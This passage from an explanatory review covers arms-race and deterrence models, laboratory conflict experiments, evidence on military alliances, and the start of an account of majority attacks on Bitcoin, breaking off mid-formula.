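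Coe concludes that making war more costly can prevent it but leave both rivals worse off. If outsiders reduced what the war leaves from 80 to 60, the rivals in the example would stay at peace, but each would get 35 a year instead of 40. They would be better off only if the greater cost of war also let them cut their joint spending on arms from 30 to below 20. But war hurts many people besides the two governments, so outsiders may still have good reason to prevent it.

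Coe's main case is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States tried to contain Iraq to stop it from threatening its neighbours, massacring its own people or rebuilding its weapons programmes. Coe argues that sanctions and inspections could keep the chance of an Iraqi nuclear weapon low, but only if the United States kept paying to enforce them. In his account, the United States went to war once it came to see containment as more expensive.

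That explanation depends on what American leaders expected the war to cost. The fighting lasted far longer than they had planned, so containment may have been cheaper after all.

### When a build-up stops

The models so far let states choose a new level of arms in each period. But tanks and fortresses last for years, so Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, studies arms that accumulate. In each period, each of two states decides whether to build one more unit, then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack.

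In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least M times as many units as the defender. The build-up stops at the first level where neither state could win by building once more while the other did not. If each has n units, this requires n + 1 < Mn, or

n > 1/(M − 1)

If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, the two states stop arming at one unit each. If it needs 1.5 times as much, they stop at three, and if it needs only 1.1 times as much, they stop at 11. A state also needs more arms if its rival can build for longer without being noticed. When an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, each state needs more than two units if its rival can secretly add one, and more than six if its rival can secretly add three.

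If the states build at the same pace, the build-up itself does not cause a war. A state that stops too early is in more danger, because its rival can get far enough ahead to attack. But the expected cost of the whole build-up may lead the states to fight at the start.

In one of Fearon's examples, each unit costs half a state's income for one period, the loser's territory adds 80% to the winner's income, and δ is 0.9. The chance of winning follows the ratio form. If each state's income is 100 per period, the formulas give these average payoffs:

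| Decisiveness, r | Starting units each | Stable level each | Build up to the stable level | Build once and fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 76.6 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 90.5 | 86.0 |

With r = 1, the states only just prefer the build-up to war. With r = 2, they have to build twice as much, so they fight if they start with nothing. If they already have four units each, they have paid most of the cost and prefer finishing the build-up to fighting.

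These figures assume that arms cost nothing to maintain. Fearon finds that upkeep raises the level of arms needed for stability, because winning a war would also end that expense. If upkeep is high enough, no level of arms is stable.

An arms-control treaty cannot safely hold both states below the stable level, because a state that broke the treaty could conquer the other before the other could respond. But a treaty can help them reduce their arms together. Suppose each has four units of arms, and better relations have lowered the stable level to three each. If only one state cuts to three, the other may gain by attacking. Both can safely cut at the same time if each can check what the other is doing. Better inspections can also lower the stable level by shortening the time a state has to build in secret.

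Rival states are harder to predict when their aims differ. If one wants territory and the other wants only safety, the peaceful state will arm to prevent an attack, but the state that wants territory has little reason to arm if it expects its rival to match it. Neither can be sure what the other will do. In Fearon's five numerical examples, the chance of war is at most about 1.5%, and the arms race usually ends with the peaceful state more heavily armed. But if both states build one unit, the chance of war from that point ranges from 2% to 46%.

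A large difference in building speed is more dangerous. With r = 1 and territory that adds 80% to the winner's income, a state that builds more than 1.25 times as fast as its rival will attack as soon as both have built their first units. Equal rounds of building would never erase its advantage, so it has no reason to spend income on more of them.

### Attacks on unfinished defences

A defender may be too weak to deter an attack until its build-up is complete. In the earlier ratio contest with a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 4, deterrence requires a defence of 64. A rival can expect to gain 12 by attacking a defender with only 36. Suppose the rival holds back because the defender gives it trade terms worth 4 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those terms are worth 40 if they continue.

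The defender now announces that it will raise its defence to 64 by next year and then end the favourable terms. The rival can attack now and gain 12, or take 4 this year and nothing afterwards. It attacks, although it would have stayed at peace if the defender had left its defences unchanged.

The defender could try to avert this preventive attack by promising to keep the trade terms forever. But once its defences are complete, it will have no reason to keep the promise. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way, because the side growing stronger can't commit to future concessions.

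The defender can avoid the attack by building more slowly. If it raises its defence from 36 to 41, then to 47, 56 and 64 over four years, and keeps the trade terms until it has finished, the rival does better each year by waiting than by attacking. The rival's chance to attack loses some value, but the 4 it receives from the trade terms makes up for the loss. Building in two equal steps would be too fast, because the rival would lose more in the first year than the trade terms are worth.

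A very fast build-up can also work if the defender finishes before the rival can organise an attack. A defender that can finish in three months has little to fear from an army that needs six months to mobilise. The danger is greatest when the build-up is fast enough to threaten the rival with a large loss but slow enough to give it time to attack.

Hiding the build-up doesn't reliably solve this problem, because the possibility of secret arming can make rivals suspicious of states that aren't arming. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that if everyone can see a state's decision to arm, the threat of a preventive attack can stop it from arming, so no war follows. If a state might be arming in secret, its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. They use this to explain the invasion of Iraq, whereas Coe emphasises the cost of containment. The two accounts are partly compatible,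 since inspections are part of that cost and also reduce uncertainty about whether a state is arming.

A state has an especially strong reason to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it is finished, because attacking could be far more dangerous once the rival has a weapon. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Bressler and colleagues cite both attacks as a reason not to conclude from their model that spreading nuclear weapons would bring peace. In a model by Coe and Muhammet Bas, a state may invest in a nuclear programme partly to get a better deal for giving it up, which makes it harder for others to judge what the programme is for.

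Defences that can't support an attack reduce the danger. Suppose the new forces in the example could also invade, and the rival expected to lose 20 once they were complete. Even the four-year build-up would then fail, because in the last year of the build-up the rival could gain 2.3 by attacking, while waiting would bring it 4 that year but an expected loss of 20 the next.

An ally can protect the defender in the meantime. If it stations 28 units alongside the defender's 36, the rival no longer gains by attacking, and the ally can withdraw its forces as the defender adds its own. But the ally must send its troops quickly or without much warning. If the rival learns that the troops will arrive next year, it has the same reason to attack now as when the defender announced its own build-up.

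## What laboratory experiments show

The models so far assume that agents attack only when they expect to gain and buy no more defence than they need. Researchers can test these assumptions by paying people to play simple versions of these conflicts. Because the researchers set the payoffs, they know when an attack or a defence loses money, which is rarely clear for a real government.

### Strikes that gain nothing

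In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), 228 students played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned AU$1.70 to AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy a "rocket" for AU$1. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the other player lost all their lottery earnings so far and 90% of their later ones. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered this loss, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

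A strike earned the attacker nothing, so players who cared only about money, and knew that the other player did too, would never strike or buy rockets. But when both players could see each other's arsenals, they spent an average of AU$7.22 each on rockets, and at least one player struck in 13 of the 29 pairs.

Even so, arming did deter attack. In this version, nobody struck an opponent who had at least as many rockets. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round, and all 12 stayed at peace. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point. Thirteen of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as a player had the advantage. But each player in the 12 evenly matched pairs spent AU$12 on rockets, at least 29% of what the lotteries paid them.

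A player who expected the other to keep arming could save money by striking. A player one rocket ahead in the second round could end the race for AU$1.50, or spend up to AU$11 more to stay ahead. This is a small version of Coe's costly peace. Most players who bought rockets (82%) said they wanted protection, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. Three players struck in the last round, when a strike could no longer protect them or save them money, so a few may have acted out of spite. But spite is probably not the main motive for attacks in general. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports growing evidence against the idea that spite towards outsiders causes aggression between groups.

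Abbink and colleagues also tried three other versions of the game:

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player (AU$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arsenals visible | 13 of 29 | 7.22 |
| Arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 | 7.60 |
| Visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | 2.43 |
| The same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 | 3.27 |

Hiding the arsenals made strikes much rarer. In 16 pairs one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of those players struck. All three strikes in this version ruined both players, and one of the strikers later called it a mistake. In Wu and Amin's model, by contrast, visible security deterred attacks better than hidden security. But an attacker in the model lost only a small fixed amount if the attack failed, while a player in the experiment could lose everything if a strike failed. Players also kept arming when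 nobody could see their rockets, whereas the operator in the model would have been tempted to cut back.

A head start made peace much harder to keep. Of the 21 strikes in that version, 15 came when only half a rocket separated the players. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, the gap had reached at least one and a half rockets. A leader may strike a rival who is close behind for fear of being overtaken, but feel safe enough not to strike one who is far behind.

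Trade reduced strikes without strengthening defences. In each round, the players could divide AU$7, which was more than their two lotteries combined could pay, and they usually agreed to split it equally. A strike ended the trade permanently. Trade raised S, the value of staying at peace in the first section's inequality.

Fear and the cost of an arms race don't explain every unprofitable attack. In *Fight or Flight* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven, 2020), players who didn't know each other's strength competed for a prize by choosing to fight, flee or wait. Weaker players tended to flee, as the theory predicted, but some players fought for gain when fighting was not their best choice. However, *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* (2022) notes that people rarely harmed other groups in earlier economic games. This may mean that few people attack without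 some hope of gain or reason for fear.

### Defenders who won't surrender

In *Fight or Flight?*, Deck and Sheremeta (2012) tested whether defenders surrender when fighting isn't worth it. In their "game of siege", the attacker needs to win only one battle, so the defender has to win every one. Whoever spends more on a battle wins it, and both sides lose what they spend. Each of 96 students played 20 games against changing opponents, half as attacker and half as defender.

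Victory was always worth 50 to the attacker. In the last battle, a defender who values victory at 150 can expect to net 100, because the attacker is willing to spend up to 50. Each earlier battle reduces this gain by another 50, so the defender breaks even over three battles and should fight. If there are four battles, or if victory is worth only 100 to the defender, the defender should spend nothing and let the attacker win the first battle.

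Defenders spent nothing in fewer than 5% of the battles in which they should have surrendered. Their average spending in those battles was 15.0 when victory was worth 100 to the defender, and 18.4 when there were four battles.

| Battles | Value to defender | Defender holds out: predicted | Defender holds out: observed | Attacker's average gain: predicted | Attacker's average gain: observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
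| 3 | 150 | 31% | 41% | 0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0% | 29% | 50 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 150 | 0% | 27% | 50 | 3.2 |

Defenders lost between 6.7 and 17.4 on average through this stubbornness, when they could have lost nothing by surrendering. But it also took away most of the attackers' profit. If starting an attack had cost 12, attackers would have lost money on average in all three versions. In theory, attacking would still have been worthwhile in the last two versions at a cost just under 50. A weak defender may therefore be harder to exploit than theory suggests, as long as attackers expect it to fight.

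In the version with three battles and a value of 150, attackers lost 6 on average and would have done better never to attack. They did not seem to learn this, as neither side's total spending fell over the 20 contests. Deck and Sheremeta suggest that people may enjoy winning for its own sake, or may keep fighting because of what they have already spent. The second explanation fits the rise in defenders' spending from 26.8 in the first battle to 39.2 in the third, when theory predicts a constant 25.

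Attackers often concentrated their spending on one battle. In nearly half of the contests that lasted at least three battles, the largest attack was more than ten times the size of the next largest. Defenders couldn't tell when the largest attack would come, so they had to spend in every battle.

Defenders may also fight hard because losing what they own feels worse than failing to gain something new. *The Attack-and-Defense Conflict with the Gun-and-Butter Dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2024) cites a 2018 experiment by Chowdhury and others in which the defender owned the prize from the start. Defenders put in more effort than attackers, which the experimenters attributed to loss aversion. The 2024 paper's own analysis is purely theoretical and shows that defenders can put in more effort even without loss aversion. In its model, each side divides its resources between weapons and goods,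 and an attacker that wins takes the defender's goods. If the attacker has ample resources, the defender puts in more effort whenever its cost per unit of effort is less than three quarters of the attacker's. At equal costs, a defender with resources of 100 puts in 27.6 units and the attacker 30.9, so the model doesn't explain why defenders would put in more effort without a cost advantage.

### Groups of attackers against groups of defenders

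De Dreu, Gross and colleagues had 276 people play in 46 contests, each with three attackers and three defenders (*In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, 2016). Everyone received 20 units per round and privately chose how much to give to their group's fight. If the attackers gave more in total than the defenders, they shared whatever the defenders had kept. Otherwise, everyone kept what they had not given.

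Neither side has a single best contribution. If defenders always gave the same amount, attackers could give slightly more and win, so in theory both sides should vary what they give. De Dreu and colleagues calculated the average contributions in two ways, treating each person as a separate player or each group as a single player:

| | Each attacker gives | Each defender gives | Attackers win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
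| Predicted, separate players | 3.4 | 3.3 | 32% |
| Predicted, groups as single players | 5.4 | 7.3 | 38% |
| Observed | 7.7 | 10.6 | 22.5% |

De Dreu and colleagues report that attackers gave less than predicted. But they seem to have compared the average given by each attacker with 10.15, the predicted total for all three attackers. The probabilities they list for individual attackers give a predicted average of 3.4. Attackers therefore gave more than twice as much as predicted, and defenders more than three times as much. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* (2022) supports this reading, as it found that people gave less to attack than to defence, and more than predicted to both.

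The defenders' extra spending protected them, since attackers won less often than predicted, but it may have been more than they needed. Under the separate-player prediction, defenders would give 3.3 each and survive about 68% of the time. They actually gave 10.6 each, against stronger attacks, and survived 77.5% of the time.

Defenders' contributions also varied less within each group than attackers' did, and few defenders gave nothing. This suggests that defenders coordinated better, although theory predicts much of this difference even if nobody has trouble coordinating. It predicts that each attacker will give nothing about 53% of the time, and each defender only 1% of the time. Attackers actually gave nothing in 23% to 31% of their decisions, so they contributed more often than a payoff-maximiser would.

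Two experiments that changed the rules provide better evidence. In one, people could pay to fine members of their own group. This cut the share of attackers who gave nothing from 23% to 13%, but attackers won no more often. In the other, members of each group chose in turn and could see what earlier members had given. Attackers then won 35% of the time instead of 20%, although defenders gave about as much as before.

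Seeing earlier choices probably helped attackers combine their efforts in the same round and avoid wasting money when the others held back. Fines made people contribute more but didn't help them choose the same round. Defenders have less need to coordinate their timing, because they have to guard against an attack in every round. Disrupting attackers' communications might therefore protect a defender as much as adding to its own forces would.

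### Allies before and after victory

In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) used experiments with 240 students in Munich to test whether free riding and the prospect of a fight over the prize weaken alliances as much as theory predicts. In most of the games, two allies faced a single opponent in a ratio contest with r = 1 for a prize of 450. Some pairs of allies shared the prize equally if they won, while others had to fight each other for all of it. In a separate game, pairs who had not been allies fought each other for the same prize.

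The following figures are for the second half of the experiment, when the players had some experience:

| Who is spending | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two allies together, sharing the prize | 50 | 148 |
| Their opponent | 100 | 137 |
| Two allies together, before fighting over the prize | 18 | 134 |
| Their opponent | 72 | 165 |
| Each former ally in the fight over the prize | 112.5 | 171 |
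| Each stranger in the same fight | 112.5 | 180 |

Most players spent too much, so high spending alone doesn't show that the allies avoided free riding. But in theory, two allies who shared the prize should together have spent half as much as their opponent, or the same amount if they had acted as a single player. They actually spent slightly more than their opponent. Free riding therefore seems to have had little effect on their total spending, although about a third of these allies said they had tried to benefit from their partner's effort.

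The prospect of a later fight with each other made no significant difference to how much the allies spent against their opponent, though it made more of them say they had tried to free ride (48%). After winning, they fought each other about as hard as strangers did. In the early rounds, players fought harder against an ally who had spent heavily against the common opponent, perhaps because they expected a tough fight.

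This made victory worth little. At the average spending levels in the table, two allies who had to fight each other over the prize would each lose about 43 per contest, whereas theory predicts a gain of 13.5. A defensive coalition can avoid this second fight unless it captures something or its members disagree about who should pay for the war.

When players can choose whether to join an alliance, the strongest may stay out. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013), 231 people played similar contests. In some rounds, two of the three players could say whether they wanted to join forces, while in others the computer decided for them. Players chose an alliance between 49% and 63% of the time, depending on which option carried a small fee.

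Players who spent heavily when they fought alone were less likely to choose an alliance. They had good reason to avoid one, because when the computer assigned them to an alliance, they spent even more while their partners spent less. A voluntary coalition may therefore lack the members that would contribute most, even if those who do join free ride less than theory predicts.

Players in alliances they had chosen spent more than players in alliances imposed on them. But they won only 48.2% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the imposed alliances, because their opponents also spent more. Their average payoff was lower, at 40.4 compared with 46.8. In a contest for a prize, extra commitment can provoke more resistance. It helps a defensive coalition more if attackers can see it and choose not to attack.

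### Students, small stakes and limited losses

Most of these experiments used students, but other people overspend too. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, ran a contest between one attacker and one defender with 12,863 people in 51 countries. They recruited people of different ages through an online panel, and repeated the study with representative samples in the United Kingdom. In the contests they analysed, people overspent on both attack and defence. They also spent slightly more against people from their own country than against foreigners.

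The stakes were small in all of these experiments. In Romano and colleagues' main study, players had only ten minutes' average wages to keep or spend on fighting. The students in Abbink and colleagues' experiment earned about AU$31.50 in an hour. When Ke and colleagues doubled the prize, players spent about twice as much, so they wasted a similar share of it and seemed no more careful with the larger sum. But doubling a small prize is weak evidence of how a government would decide when it could lose its country.

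The rules also leave out much of what makes deterrence by denial work. In most of these contests, both sides chose their effort at the same time, so a defender couldn't build a visible defence before the attacker decided whether to attack. Attackers also paid no fixed cost to begin. Abbink and colleagues' game comes closest to including these conditions, and in it visible arsenals deterred every strike against an equal or stronger opponent.

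No player could lose much more than the experimenters had given them. De Dreu and colleagues paid every participant at least their €10 fee. Deck and Sheremeta gave each student $20 to cover losses, and no one left with less than $13.25. Such limits can make attacks look more attractive than they would be outside the laboratory. In the first section's example, an attacker that would lose 50 if it failed needed a chance of success above 0.47. If someone else covered all but 10 of that loss, it would need only a chance above 0.27. The experiments may therefore better predict the behaviour of leaders who can make others bear the losses than of those who would lose everything themselves.

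## What the record of military alliances shows

Unlike the participants in the experiments, governments can lose their countries. They have signed hundreds of alliances since 1816, and political scientists have used this history to find out whether attackers avoid states whose allies have promised to defend them. For each pair of states in each year, researchers usually treat one as the possible attacker and the other as its target, and record whether the first starts a militarised dispute with the second. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as attacks, and most never become wars.

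### Promises to defend, to attack and to stay out

Early studies treated all alliances alike and disagreed about whether they prevented or caused wars. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds argued that alliances make very different promises, which should have opposite effects. Only 48% of the alliances in her data promise defence. Others promise to join an attack, or to stay neutral while a partner fights someone else.

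Leeds found that from 1816 to 1944, states with an ally pledged to defend them faced fewer disputes, while states whose possible attacker had an offensive or neutrality pact faced more. In *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011), Johnson and Leeds extended the data to 2001 and again found that defence pacts deter.

Benson, in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), used Leeds's categories for the years up to 2000 and got a weaker result. An offensive pact made a possible attacker about 2.2 times as likely to start a dispute. A defence pact made its holder about 7% less likely to face one, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Benson's study covers almost the same years as Johnson and Leeds's, so the results probably differ because the studies control for different factors. An effect that depends on which factors are controlled for is unlikely to be large.

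The findings on offensive pacts also depend on very few treaties. Three agreements account for 60% of the disputes that states with such pacts started before 1945. One of them, an 1856 treaty in which Austria, Britain and France agreed to enforce the peace that ended the Crimean War, was really meant to deter Russia. When Benson removed the 215 most influential of 69,730 observations from Leeds's analysis, the link between offensive pacts and disputes was no longer statistically significant, but defence pacts still seemed to deter disputes.

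### What brings an ally into a war

Benson sorted alliances again, by whether they aim to change the existing situation or preserve it, and by what obliges the allies to fight. The last column compares each type with having no alliance:

| What the allies promise | Number, 1816–2000 | Effect on the yearly chance of a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To join any war, whoever starts it | 33 | a member is 249% more likely to start one |
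| To use force unless an opponent meets a stated demand | 19 | no clear effect |
| To help once someone attacks a member | 139 | a member is 18% less likely to face one |
| To help against a threat, even before an attack | 64 | a member is 25% more likely to face one |
| To help, but with a way out | 64 | no clear effect |

Only the plainest kind of defensive promise deters, and its effect is small. It lowers the chance that a given state starts a dispute with a given target in a given year from 0.63%, the rate without an alliance, to 0.52%. A state with ten possible attackers would face a dispute every 19 years on average instead of every 16.

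The promise reduces the risk of violence more when a major power makes it to a minor one. The yearly chance of a violent dispute with each possible attacker then falls by 39%, from 0.51% to 0.31%. A state with ten possible attackers would face one violent dispute every 32 years instead of every 20. Benson found no other combination of treaty and partner that deterred violence.

Britain and Poland's treaty of August 1939 allowed either to act against a threat before any attack. Benson offers two reasons why such treaties are associated with more disputes. An enemy that expects the allies to strike first has a reason to attack before they do, and governments may sign these treaties only when war already looks close. Germany invaded Poland a week after the treaty, which fits the second reason. The first may matter more for major powers. A major power that had such a treaty with another major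 power was 174% more likely to face a violent dispute than one with no alliance. Similarly, in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, an ally makes peace safer only if it helps no one but the victim.

Many American alliance treaties leave room to stay out of a war. The 1954 treaty with Taiwan, for example, obliged each side to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which allowed Congress to refuse. Promises like this were associated with roughly a third fewer non-violent disputes against minor powers, but no clear reduction in violent ones.

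### Strong allies and close allies

An attacker has more to fear from an ally that is strong and likely to come to the target's aid. Johnson, Leeds and Wu tested both qualities on data from 1816 to 2000. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports that disputes were 25% less likely against states with strong allies than against states with allies of average strength. They were 31% less likely against states whose allies had foreign policies very similar to their own than against states whose allies' policies were of average similarity. The results held even when the target was weaker than its potential attacker.

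Johnson and colleagues also found that an ally's strength and reliability each matter more when the other is missing. This is a little surprising, because if attackers simply multiplied an ally's strength by the chance that it would come, extra strength would matter most in a reliable ally. The result makes more sense if either quality alone deters most attackers, leaving few for the other to deter.

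### Danger that comes before the alliance

All these comparisons have the same weakness, which is that governments look for allies when they expect trouble. Suppose 100 states have a dangerous neighbour and 100 do not. Without an ally, a threatened state has a 10% chance of being attacked each year, and a safe one has a 1% chance. An ally cuts either risk by 40%. If 80 of the threatened states find allies but only 20 of the safe ones do, the average risk is 4.9% a year for the allied states and 2.8% for the others. A researcher who couldn't tell which neighbours were dangerous would conclude that alliances increase the risk by about three quarters.

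Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers challenged the case for deterrence in *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015) by looking at what followed when states formed defensive alliances. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, they found that new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars before 1945, and with fewer disputes but no fewer wars after 1945. They took this as support for the "steps to war" theory, in which an alliance alarms a rival, who responds with threats or alliances of its own. They tried to account for the fact that threatened states seek allies, but acknowledged that they had not solved this problem and could not show cause and effect.

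Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that the finding that defence pacts deter attack holds under many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues made to the research design. They argued that the change that reversed the result may suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but not a test of deterrence. Both theories may be partly right, since an alliance could alarm a rival in its first years and still discourage attacks in later decades.

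*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (Morrow 2017) uses a formal model to work out when alliances should deter and when they should provoke, and concludes that both sides of the debate had included cases that belonged in neither test. Its re-analysis of their data suggests that alliances provoke only where the two states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter where they do. One possible reason is that old enemies already know they are enemies, so a new ally adds strength without revealing anything new about intentions. Between states with no such history, the alliance itself may be the first sign of hostility.

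*Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (Campbell 2019) tries to deal with the hidden danger directly. Starting from Johnson and Leeds's data, Campbell estimated two equations together, one predicting whether a state has a defender against a particular rival and the other predicting whether that rival starts a dispute. This method lets unmeasured causes, such as the rival's intentions, affect both outcomes. Campbell found that alliances neither deter nor provoke disputes.

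For this to work, Campbell needed something that affects a state's chance of having an ally but affects its chance of being attacked only through the alliance. He used the infant mortality rate and its yearly change. He reasoned that a government under pressure to improve public services may rely on allies so that it can spend less on its own forces. But infant mortality also reflects poverty and weak government, which could attract attackers whether or not the state has an ally. Campbell controls for income, civil war and military strength, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

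The direction of the result is also puzzling. If hidden danger leads states to form alliances, alliances will look less effective than they are, as in the example of the 200 states. Correcting for this should strengthen the deterrent effect that Johnson and Leeds found, but in Campbell's analysis the effect disappears. Campbell suggests one bias in the other direction. If a strong neighbour never intended to attack, an alliance against it will seem to have worked. His analysis also differs from theirs in other ways, so it can't show how much of the original effect was real.

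### How often allies keep their promises

Studies in the 1980s concluded that states joined their allies in war only about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) pointed out that these studies had ignored what the treaties promised. The Southeast Asian alliance SEATO, for instance, obliged the United States to fight only against communist aggression, so the United States had no duty under the treaty to defend Pakistan against India in 1971.

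When Leeds and colleagues counted only the wars that a treaty covered, they found that allies honoured 74.5% of their commitments between 1816 and 1944. This figure includes promises not to attack a partner, which a state can keep by doing nothing.

*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that allies had honoured only 50% of their commitments in war. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, put the rate for defence pacts alone at 41%. Its figures imply that allies honoured 36 of 59 promises of defence before 1945 (61%) and 6 of 43 afterwards (14%).

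The figure for the later period depends heavily on what counts as keeping a promise. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count an ally as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. By this standard, the United States broke every promise of defence that a war activated between 1945 and 2003. There were five such cases:

- Two came from crises in the Taiwan Strait, in 1954–55 and 1958.
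- One was the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, because the United States also had a separate agreement with Pakistan.
- Two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

Storm argues that this method fails to count help that falls short of war. In 1958, American warships escorted Taiwanese supply ships to islands under Chinese bombardment, and Taiwan kept the islands. An ally that prevents a defeat without fighting has arguably served the treaty's purpose. The method also leaves out the only time NATO has invoked its promise of collective defence, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

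The latest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is higher. Using updated data covering two centuries, they found that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered. They too found that alliances with many members were less reliable after 1945, but a few closely related cases explain the drop.

### Alliances that nobody tests

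Even a perfect count of how often allies kept their promises to fight would miss the most successful alliances. An attacker that believes the allies will fight may never attack, so the alliance never appears in the count. Attackers have more reason to test alliances they think will fail.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them, the ally would fight 95% of the time, and in the other 20 it would fight 30% of the time. On average, allies would keep their promises 82% of the time. Suppose also that attackers can roughly tell the two kinds apart, and challenge four of the reliable alliances and ten of the unreliable ones. If every challenge led to war, allies would fight in an average of 6.8 of the 14 wars, or 49%. If attackers stopped challenging the reliable alliances, the figure would fall to 30%, even though those alliances would be deterring more attacks.

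Wars tested 53% of the defence pacts in force between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those in force between 1945 and 2003. Storm reports that the tested alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data include few major powers and many fairly weak states. The fall from 61% to 14% in the share of tested pacts that allies honoured may therefore reflect a change in which alliances attackers chose to test, as well as any change in how allies behave. We can't tell from the data how much of the fall each explains.

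The bias can run in either direction. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, argue that a state with an unreliable ally attracts more disputes but is also more willing to make concessions, so fewer of those disputes become wars. In the example, if half the challenges to reliable alliances led to war but only a fifth of the challenges to unreliable ones did, allies would fight in about 63% of wars. If states with unreliable allies always gave in, the figure would be 95%, above the true average. A rate of 75% or 50% in actual wars could therefore understate or overstate how often allies in general would fight.

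An attacker can still learn from the broken promises when an alliance is likely to fail. Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that states were more likely to break a promise if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed the treaty. Major powers and non-democracies also broke promises more often. Nieman and Gibler, however, find that democracies are no more reliable than other states once the analysis accounts for how dangerous their surroundings are, and that allies in more dangerous surroundings break more promises. If so, allies are least dependable where their partners are most likely to need them, and a potential attacker can see this.

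### Whether allies deter by denial

An ally can deter an attack by denial or by punishment, but a year without a dispute looks the same either way.

Leeds's results for 1816 to 1944 are probably better evidence for denial than results that include the Cold War. Schelling observed that, until nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's forces before it could do great harm to the enemy's people. Naval blockades and, later, bombing were partial exceptions. An ally in the nineteenth century could therefore deter an attacker mainly by making the war harder to win.

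After 1945, some allies had nuclear weapons and could punish an attacker without first winning on the battlefield. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) studied the years from 1950 to 2000 and found that having a nuclear-armed ally deterred attacks, but that stationing the ally's nuclear weapons abroad did not deter them further. They conclude that the case for keeping American nuclear weapons in Europe is particularly weak.

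We would expect this if nuclear allies deter by punishment, since a missile can deliver the same retaliation from a submarine as from a base near the border. Stationing soldiers abroad could still strengthen deterrence, because soldiers can also help to resist an invasion. Nuclear allies may also deter by more than the threat of punishment, since most nuclear powers have large conventional forces too.

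Johnson, Leeds and Wu found that states whose alliances required a high level of military coordination in peacetime were 23% less likely to face a dispute than states whose alliances required little. This is a better hint that denial matters, because joint planning and training help armies fight side by side, while an ally needs much less of either to retaliate on its own. But coordination may also deter by showing that the ally is serious, so this evidence isn't decisive.

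Unlike an alliance, a state's own forces don't depend on whether others will come to its aid. *Military Spending and War* combines 75 years of data on defence budgets and armed conflict. Higher spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly but persistently in the long run. It had a much larger effect on the number of battlefield casualties in the wars that did happen. This fits a defence that makes war deadlier without deterring many attackers, but military budgets also pay for forces that can invade, so the deterrent effect of purely defensive spending could be larger.

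## Blockchains, computer networks and AI systems

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, whose owners may be anonymous and can join or leave at any time. The owners act much like a defensive coalition, because the record is safe as long as honest members outweigh any attacker. Researchers can estimate the cost of attacking a blockchain, whereas they can't look up what it would have cost to invade a country that was never invaded.

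### Outvoting a blockchain

In Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, computer owners called miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. About every ten minutes one of them succeeds, adds a block of transactions to the record, and is paid in new bitcoins and fees. If two versions of the record exist, miners are supposed to follow the one that took more computing work to produce.

Someone with more than half of the computing power can therefore rewrite the record of recent transactions. In this majority attack, the attacker buys something with bitcoins and, while waiting for the seller to deliver, secretly builds another version of the record in which the same bitcoins went to one of the attacker's own accounts. Once the secret version is longer, the attacker publishes it and keeps both the goods and the bitcoins.

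Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, works out what it takes to deter this. Let P be the payment for each block. Miners keep joining until their combined running costs are about P per block, so P also determines how much an attacker has to outspend. If the attacker has A times the honest miners' computing power and needs the time of t blocks, it spends AtP. The attack is unprofitable if

AtP > V

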